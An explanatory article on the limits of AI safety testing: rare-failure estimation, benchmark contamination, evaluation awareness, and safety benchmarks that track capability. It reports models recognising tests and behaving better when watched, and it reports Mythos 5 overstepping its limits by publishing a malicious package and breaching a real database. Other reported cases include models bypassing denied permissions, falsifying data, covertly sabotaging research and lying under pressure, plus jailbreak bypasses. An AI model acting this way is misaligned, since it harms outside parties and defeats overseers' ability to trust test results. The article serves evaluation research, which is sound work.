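at least one right: 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4)

all four right: C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that slips once in six scores 100% on the first measure and 33% on the second.

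On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly, and they could solve at least one prompt in every family of four. When they had to get all four prompts right on all four tries, for 16 correct answers, their average fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Kelly and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks measure the most a model can do without showing what it does every time.

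The test uses prompts that models had failed, so the 85.8% figure doesn't predict results on everyday questions. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, and they weren't asked to repeat this 16 times. Misread pictures caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, so the low floors reflect poor image perception more than poor reasoning.

A safeguard must hold every time, because an attacker needs only one success. Some capability claims also need evidence of reliability. One good payroll is enough to support the claim "this agent can prepare a payroll", but "this agent can prepare our payroll every month without supervision" needs a long run of them. Capability claims are easier to support than safety claims mainly because developers usually claim that a model can do a task, not that it will do it reliably.

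The exam also shows that real failures can be far from independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, its 97.8% score on single tries would mean getting all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors cluster on certain prompts. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. Clustering helps most users, who never encounter the bad prompts, but it also helps an attacker, who can reuse a prompt that works.

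### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have tried to measure rare failures without running millions of tests. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers often. They then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer:

estimated rate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models, respectively, would write x. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate for the original is then one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and 500 samples were enough for rates of about this size. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*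 (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered model. It samples from the original and keeps shifting effort to partly written answers that seem likely to become harmful.

These methods begin with a particular request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small sample of requests to forecast the risk from the worst request in a much larger set. The researchers estimate the probability p that each sampled request produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Across a wider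 range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%, and the forecast was too low about a third of the time.

An estimate of the failure rate that is within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is "no failures seen". However, these methods are least proven where the stakes are highest. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only in tiny models of one, two or four layers, and the "failure" was just the choice of a particular next token. Their method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when missing a danger counted more than a false alarm.

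### Inputs that somebody chose

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that the test prompts are representative of real ones, that the judge is right and that the released model is the one the testers saw. Ordinary use makes these assumptions doubtful. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

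Adversaries break the assumptions because they choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random. Suppose one phrasing in a billion makes a model answer harmful requests. Three million random tests would miss it with a probability of 99.7%, and the testers would correctly report a failure rate below one in a million for random prompts. If somebody then finds the phrasing and posts it online, the failure rate is 100% for everyone who copies it. The bomb-making instructions that one system gave in Morse code were a failure of this sort, because ordinary requests contain almost no Morse code.

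The 63% figure for 1,000 attempts also changes when an adversary makes the attempts. It is too high if the attempts all fail for the same reason or if the developer closes the account after the first ten, and too low if the attacker learns from each refusal.

Red-teaming searches for harmful inputs that an attacker might choose, but a search that finds none may have been too weak. Even if a developer has both a failure rate for ordinary use and a record of skilled attackers' unsuccessful attempts, no accepted method combines the two into a single probability of harm. The *Singapore Consensus* concludes that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour.

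### How aviation and medicine manage with finite tests

The same arithmetic applies to aviation, even though aircraft, like new drugs, go into use after a limited number of tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA considered flight software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that we can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of software reliability.

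Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve this problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input to under 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard once programmers had removed 23 faults, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Aviation engineers have the advantage of knowing how physical parts fail. Metal fatigues and circuits wear out at rates they can measure, and separate parts mostly fail independently. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, engineers can calculate that both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, without running a test that long.

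This reasoning doesn't apply to design flaws. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A language model behind a filter has the same weakness. If each layer lets through one dangerous request in a thousand, the two together let through one in a million only if their failures are independent. A disguised request may well get past both. Certification of flight software relies heavily on how engineers specified, built and checked the program, as well as on tests.

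Nobody understands how language models fail well enough to predict their failures reliably. One family of prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* has four variants designed to be equally difficult, but 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That variant caused 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three together caused 11 in 324. An engineer who understood the mechanism could have predicted which variant would cause the most failures.

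Mechanisms are less well understood in medicine than in aviation, and the rule of three directly limits what drug trials can show. A trial of 3,000 patients with no serious reaction can't exclude a reaction that affects one patient in 2,000. Regulators approve the drug anyway and find rare side effects through doctors' later reports. This works partly because the tablet a patient takes five years later contains the same molecule as the one in the trial, and because patients don't search for ways to make it harm them. By contrast, Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and evidence about one version only partly applies to the next.

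Both fields also learn from accidents. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, lists investigating incidents and near misses as a basic tool of reliability engineering, alongside statistics and failure analysis. Language models have a much shorter record of incidents, but developers could build one quickly because they can log far more conversations than any airline can log flights. These logs would help least with the rarest and gravest harms, since the damage may happen long after the conversation ends, and a society can't wait for several catastrophes to learn how often they happen.

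## Learned answers and recognised tests

Test results are misleading if the model learned a benchmark's answers in training, or if it noticed a safety test and behaved better because of it. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't correct either error.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well models write software. Each problem comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before it was fixed, and writes its own fix. Tests that the model never sees then check whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything else. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500 of them.

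In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty scoring as one of two reasons. Engineers examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that was missing from the problem description, and others checked for features that the description didn't include. About 82 of the 500 problems in the set were therefore faulty, so a model that solved only the sound problems would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

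The other reason is contamination, the leakage of test items into training data. The projects are public and developers train models on public code, so some of the problems and their solutions were in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the problem statement didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the software had gained such an option at about that version.

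OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced details of some problems or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of a problem's text and solution when given only the problem's identification number.

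Badly written tests and leaked answers make each other worse. A badly written test requires details that only someone who has seen the answer could know, so near the top of the scale, the model that has memorised more answers scores higher. OpenAI's finding is more credible because it was criticising a test set it had built itself, and its own model was among those affected. But it didn't estimate how many points leakage had added, so nobody can correct the old scores by subtracting them.

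The research group Epoch AI describes its own runs of the benchmark on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now carries the label "Flawed". Epoch had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, while OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%. Epoch cuts off the network during the test and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. This stops a model from looking up the answer, but not from recalling one it has already memorised.

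### Keeping the answers out of training

The simplest remedy is for test makers to put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every test file so that developers can filter the files out of their training data. This fails when somebody copies a question to another site without the string, or when a developer doesn't filter.

Models are less likely to have learned the answers to test items that are kept private. For GDPval, a test of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. A tester can also keep part of a benchmark secret and compare a model's scores on the secret and public parts. If the parts are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public part has probably seen it before.

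Test questions written after a model's training has ended can't have leaked into it. But each generation of models needs new questions, so a change in the score may come from the questions instead of the model. In the interim, OpenAI chose the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a newer set. When OpenAI questioned models about this set, it found some leakage there too, but much less, and no model could recite a complete fix.

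Safety tests can leak in the same way, and the same remedies work. OpenAI wrote some of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests after the model had finished training. One checks whether a model that meets a barrier during a task, such as a denied permission, looks for a way round it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have learned the answers to that test, but it may still have recognised that it was being tested.

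### How often models recognise a test

OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model, rather than about the task. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Metagaming isn't harmful in itself, but OpenAI suggests in the Astra card that results from tests where it appears can be treated much like results from leaked tests.

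Evaluation awareness is the best-known form. Testers usually measure it by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and counting the runs where that reasoning mentions that this may be a test. Some also look for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity.

| Model | Tests | Evidence counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Automated behaviour tests | Spoken suspicion | about 13% |
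| Claude Mythos Preview | Main behaviour tests | Internal activity | about 29% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | The same | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | The same | Written reasoning | 50.6% |

The Sonnet figure, which Fortune (2025) reported, is included for historical context. Only the three Apollo rows support a comparison between models, because only they use the same tests and the same kind of evidence. In its cards for two June 2026 models, Anthropic describes the problem in words. It found that Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion significantly more than earlier models, and it called Mythos 5's awareness "significant, and not always verbalized".

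According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, 6.5% of Mythos Preview's turns showed awareness of being tested in the model's internal activity but not in its words. Another 0.3% showed it in both, and 0.8% only in the words. The text therefore revealed fewer than one in twenty of the turns that the internal method clearly flagged. The internal method also makes errors, and it left a further 9.4% of turns as unclear. Anthropic still considered the overall rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably full understanding of the model's behaviour.

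Apollo, which had three days for its tests, drew a harsher conclusion about Astra. In one simulation the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Apollo wrote that low rates of misbehaviour did not provide "substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Transformer, a news site about AI, added that the true rate of test awareness may be even higher than measured, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors did.

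### Why new questions don't help

Keeping test questions private solves the problem of leaked answers, because a memorised answer works only for the question it belongs to. But a model can still recognise a new, private test as a test, because the test can share features with others, such as invented companies, conveniently placed temptations, tasks with no honest solution, and colleagues whose emails read as though a language model wrote them.

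In OpenAI's honeypot test, testers gave models extremely hard security problems and planted an easier but forbidden route to the answer. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Although OpenAI had not built training exercises to resemble the test, Astra's reasoning contained a good deal of metagaming, mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

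Making tests more like real use should help more. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra write that step while another model simulated the tools. A judge model asked to pick the genuine version from each pair picked the simulation 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

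Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour in this exercise and Astra received 34, a fall of 53%. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, the fall was about 57%. The improvement therefore isn't explained by cases where a model said it recognised a test, though this check can't rule out an effect from tests the models recognised without saying so.

### Models that notice who is asking

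A test can differ from real use in who appears to be asking, as well as in what they ask. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce on user awareness, their term for a model's use of clues about whom it is talking to. Such clues are common. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model the email address of users logged in to an Anthropic account.

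The team used 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. They placed each identity in Claude Code's email field and memory file, then gave Claude about 100 items in each of four tasks, none related to the user. Claude had to predict what it would do in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard question, grade another answer, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

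With the well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the hard questions. The grades it gave were 0.11 points lower out of ten, and outright refusals hardly changed. These average shifts are tiny, but a few people produced much larger ones. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence about its own conduct fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to treat those from the linguist Emily Bender that way. Zhong and colleagues stress that these shifts reflect on the models, not the people, none of whom seem to have sought them.

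They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the model's confidence about its own conduct in 22 of the 24, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. How often the models mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning changed far more over time. GLM-4.6, an older Chinese model, mentioned it in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. Most of the effect remained when the team switched off Sonnet 5's reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would find little evidence of it.

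Apollo found that a recent GPT model wrote about tests in up to half its runs, but the settings were very different. Apollo used elaborate scenarios designed to tempt the model, while Zhong and colleagues asked short questions with a name attached. A model that doesn't mention tests in one setting may still mention them in another.

The study has limits. The team chose tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot and dropped others that hadn't, most of which had clear right answers. The responses are mainly statements and grades, not consequential actions. The pattern also varies by model. On GLM-5.2, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name caused the largest shift, and Askell's ranked 45th. Most safety tests use made-up names, so they can't detect behaviour that depends on a real one.

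### When a model takes the real world for a test

The opposite mistake has already caused damage. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises, leaving the connection live. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most people use to install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

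In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic considered the three cases known at the time to be closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic now thinks it trusted what the models said too much. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

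Anthropic also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model said that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still carried on in roughly 45% of replays, about the same rate as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from doing so. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

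So a count of how often models mention tests can understate or overstate how much recognising a test affects their behaviour. The models that Zhong and colleagues studied reacted to something they didn't mention, while Mythos 5 kept mentioning a simulation that only partly explained what it did. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled the monitoring software, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about half when Anthropic removed it.

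Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never tried a security exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the setting as fake. It was right this time, so Anthropic is unsure how far the figures apply to the real world.

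### What a model can fake

A little algebra shows when recognition spoils a result. Suppose a model takes a share a of its tests for tests, and a share d of its real work for tests. Let t be its rate of harmful actions when it thinks it is in a test, and r the rate when it thinks the situation is real. If the situations are otherwise alike,

rate measured in tests = a·t + (1 − a)·r

rate in real use = d·t + (1 − d)·r

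and subtracting one from the other gives

error of the test = (a − d)(t − r)

A model might recognise half its tests and mistake 1% of its real work for a test. If it does harm 0.2% of the time when it suspects a test (t) and 2% of the time when it doesn't (r), its harm rate is 1.1% in testing but almost 2% in real use. If the model instead behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, t is larger than r and the test exaggerates the danger. The danger in real use then grows with d, the share of real work that the model takes for a test.

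The error disappears if a equals d, which requires tests that look like real work, or if t equals r, which requires a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. OpenAI tried to estimate r directly in its second calculation by excluding the runs that mentioned a test. This works only to the extent that the model's words reveal when it has recognised one.

People often say that a model can hide an ability but can't fake one, whereas it can fake good conduct. The claim about ability is nearly right. A model can't produce a working program by pretending, so if it solves a new, well-scored problem, it is able to solve it. Memorisation can still make a model look more able than it is. On the 31 near-impossible problems, GPT-5.2 appeared to have a skill but may only have been relying on memory. New questions can reveal reliance on memory, but they don't expose a model that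 behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because it can keep doing so however many new tests it is given.

Bad conduct in a test is harder to interpret. A model has no obvious reason to look worse than it is, but it may act badly only because it has correctly recognised that nothing is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute raised this possibility about its own tests of Astra, which OpenAI published in the model's card. In simulated security exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The institute noted that these results would be notably weaker evidence if Astra attacked only when it correctly judged its targets to be simulated. The PyPI incident is a reason not to dismiss such results, because a model that is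 willing to cause harm in simulations can wrongly believe it is in one.

### Questionnaires and agents

Some safety tests are obviously tests, such as a questionnaire about whether a model would copy itself to avoid being replaced. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited set of safety tests, the model plays a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

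Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such a questionnaire measures a model's safety only if the model's answers carry over to what it does as an agent, with a scaffold and tools, and its behaviour in one real situation carries over to the others that matter. Similarly, a personality questionnaire measures extraversion only if people who score high on it also behave like extraverts.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the premise about agents. An agent's input is messier than a questionnaire's, as their self-copying example showed, and an agent can do anything its tools allow, whereas a questionnaire offers two or three options. The agent's actions also change what it sees next, and its internal processing may differ too. Test recognition falls under the other premise, and they observe that most benchmarks share this problem.

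The best reply is that the same weights produce a model's answers and its actions, so training that improves one probably improves the other. A questionnaire is useful if its results correlate with how agents behave, even if it doesn't imitate their work, and it is cheap enough to run on thousands of situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves exempt questionnaires that test something narrower, such as whether a model can predict people's moral judgements.

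The reply is reasonable for rough comparisons between models. It is much weaker as support for a claim that serious failures are rare, because the failures that matter may be exactly those in which a model acts against what it says. Anthropic reports two such cases, and in both the model would have given the right answer on a questionnaire. Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and then took part in it in a simulated business. Mythos 5, shortly before it set about publishing its package, wrote that doing so on the real PyPI would not be okay, and then decided that the PyPI it was using was probably simulated.

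The alternative is to give a model tools and a simulated workplace and watch what it does. Researchers at Anthropic did this and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged an AI laboratory's research when it objected to the experiment, which it might never have admitted if asked. These tests are much closer to an agent's real work, but models can still recognise them as tests. In Apollo's simulations, Astra wrote about being tested in up to half its runs.

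## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety or capability

A model may score higher than its predecessor on a safety benchmark because it behaves better, because it recognises the test, or only because it is more capable. For example, a model that has learned more medicine makes fewer false statements about medicine, so its score will improve on a benchmark that counts false statements as unsafe, even if nobody worked on safety.

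*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many well-known safety benchmarks a developer could score higher on simply by training a larger model. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group.

### How to measure the overlap

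Ren and colleagues start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. They normalise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others. They then find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each model's capability score is its value on that sum.

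Next they rank the models by capability score and by a safety benchmark, and compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

This example uses four invented models, two capability tests and two safety tests. One safety test measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusal training.

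| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.27 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.20 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 0.45 | 45 | 90 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 2.03 | 70 | 50 |

The knowledge scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 15.8, so D's normalised knowledge score is 20/15.8, or 1.26. Its normalised maths score is 30/18.7, or 1.60. When there are only two capability tests and their scores tend to rise together, the first component always gives them equal weights of 1/√2, so D's capability score is (1.26 + 1.60)/√2, or about 2.03.

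The models rank in almost the same order on truthfulness as on capability. Only B and C change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² is 14 and ρ is −0.4. A developer that replaced A with D could announce a 40-point gain in truthfulness, even though the gain came entirely from capability and jailbreak resistance fell by 30 points.

### What the 2024 study found

Ren and colleagues applied this to 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks. All were open models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, that newer models have since overtaken. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance in the capability scores, so a single number captured most of the differences between models.

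| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a model acting as judge prefers | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that human users prefer | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.332 |
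| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.284 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventures | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so MT-Bench is no more distinct from capability than capability tests are, on average, from each other. This comparison is slightly unfair, because a test tends to correlate better with a combined score than with another single test. Eleven of the 12 capability benchmarks correlated at 0.80 or more with the combined score. By that measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look like capability tests and MT-Bench nearly does, but Chatbot Arena looks more distinct. Overall, Ren and colleagues found high correlations with capability for around half of the safety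 benchmarks.

The way a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 0 as the best score. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always says 90%, while another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are

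0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

More accurate models look better calibrated on the Brier score largely because they know more. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, calibration measured by the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955. With a measure that isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, the correlation was 0.201.

BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how a developer can misuse even a carefully made benchmark. In the ambiguous half of its questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. In the other half, the passage supplies the answer, so the questions mostly test reading, and the makers included them only for comparison. Scores on the reading half correlated with capability at 0.768, compared with −0.373 for the ambiguous half. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind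 nevertheless reported the reading half as a safety result.

### Where more capability means more risk

The negative correlations matter most for misuse. WMDP tests for knowledge that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and Ren and colleagues reversed its scores so that more right answers counted as less safe. The reversed scores on all three parts had correlations below −0.8 with capability. They acknowledge that this was inevitable because WMDP is itself a knowledge test. They consider it hard to use for safetywashing, since a developer can't improve the reversed score by making a model more capable. But unless someone has deliberately removed the dangerous knowledge from a model, its score adds little to what an ordinary capability test shows.

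Resistance to each of three kinds of jailbreak correlated negatively with capability (between −0.28 and −0.43). The more capable models could therefore give an attacker more useful information and were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which does better than GPT-2 at almost everything but may count as less safe because it could help design a weapon. The risk of accidents can fall as capability rises, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes. A single safety score that combined misuse and accident risk could rise while the danger from misuse grew.

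A rank correlation doesn't measure how large the differences between scores are. Scores on MACHIAVELLI hardly varied from model to model, so its correlation of −0.499 reflects a consistent order among models that behaved much alike.

### Tests on newer models

Later studies confirm that some safety benchmarks largely measure capability, but they also find behaviour that capability doesn't predict well. None of them repeats the full 2024 comparison on current models.

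Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They first give a model a task that gives it a reason to state a falsehood, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that the facts embarrass. They then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what the model believes. The model lies if its statement contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief is false. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (0.873) and negatively with honesty (−0.599). Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%.

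These figures show that larger models aren't automatically more honest. They are weaker evidence that larger models are less honest, because the scoring may favour weak models. It counts an answer as a lie only if the answer contradicts a belief the model holds consistently, and less knowledgeable models probably hold fewer such beliefs.

In their test of whether agents under pressure pick a forbidden tool, Sehwag and colleagues found the choice largely unrelated to general capability.

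In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran several safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success in simulated retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. When they added newer models, for a total of about 40, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks changed to −0.16 and the correlation with jailbreak resistance changed to 0.34. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

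Equally capable models could behave very differently. Among the more capable models, the share of decisions in which a model avoided blackmail and leaks ranged from 1% to 100%. After adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on this test and over half on the jailbreak test. This is consistent with training choices mattering as well as scale, though each developer contributed only a few models.

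There is also some evidence that two safety tests can agree for a reason other than capability. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, its results correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, though the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so their agreement doesn't extend to other kinds of safety. AgentHarm results had little or no correlation with whether a model avoided blackmail.

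### A narrow range of capability and a wide range of safety

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) used published results to compare ten models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, capability ranged only from 0.86 to 0.92, while robustness to an attacker who makes 100 attempts ranged from 0.15 to 0.52.

As Ulurmak and Kurban say themselves, the data can't support the conclusion that the leading models have become equally capable but not equally safe. The results come from tests with different methods, and 13 of the 70 basic scores are estimates. Their list of sources includes a directly reported 100-attempt result for only two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Both have a capability score of 0.91, and their robustness scores are 0.37 and 0.15 respectively, but part of DeepSeek's capability score is an estimate. With ten models,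 the correlation between capability and robustness is so uncertain that it could be negative, zero or positive.

The two spreads would be hard to compare even with perfect data, because capability scores cluster when the tests are too easy for the leading models. A harder test could produce widely different scores for the same ten models. The panel better supports reporting capability and robustness separately, as Ulurmak and Kurban also recommend.

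### Safety that comes with capability

A property can improve with capability and still be part of safety. For example, an agent that understands instructions better deletes fewer files by mistake, which benefits the files' owner whether the improvement came from safety research or a larger model.

Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents. But they argue that safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse as models grow, because other problems will shrink anyway. They also want developers to claim an improvement in safety only if safety has improved relative to capability.

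This is a good argument about research priorities, but it doesn't settle whether a model is safe enough to release. That depends on how often the agent deletes files, whatever the reason. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability adds little information to the capability scores, but the property it measures may still be important.

The correlations may also be high because developers who can afford larger models do more safety training. Ren and colleagues have some evidence against this. TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.697 with capability among base models, which have not been through post-training.

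A benchmark that tracks capability can also be useful for comparing two safety techniques on the same model, where capability changes little. Ren and colleagues agree that the Brier score may work this way, but they doubt that researchers will use it only for such comparisons, because researchers face strong pressure to improve their scores on a popular benchmark by any means. They note that earlier image recognition research drifted away from measures that controlled for capability. They therefore prefer benchmarks designed to remove the influence of capability, as the better calibration measure does.

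### Why a low correlation is not enough

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have almost no correlation with capability, but it would measure nothing.

R-Judge, which gives a model records of agents' actions and asks whether each is unsafe, shows how a poor score can pass for a safety measure. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is

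2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

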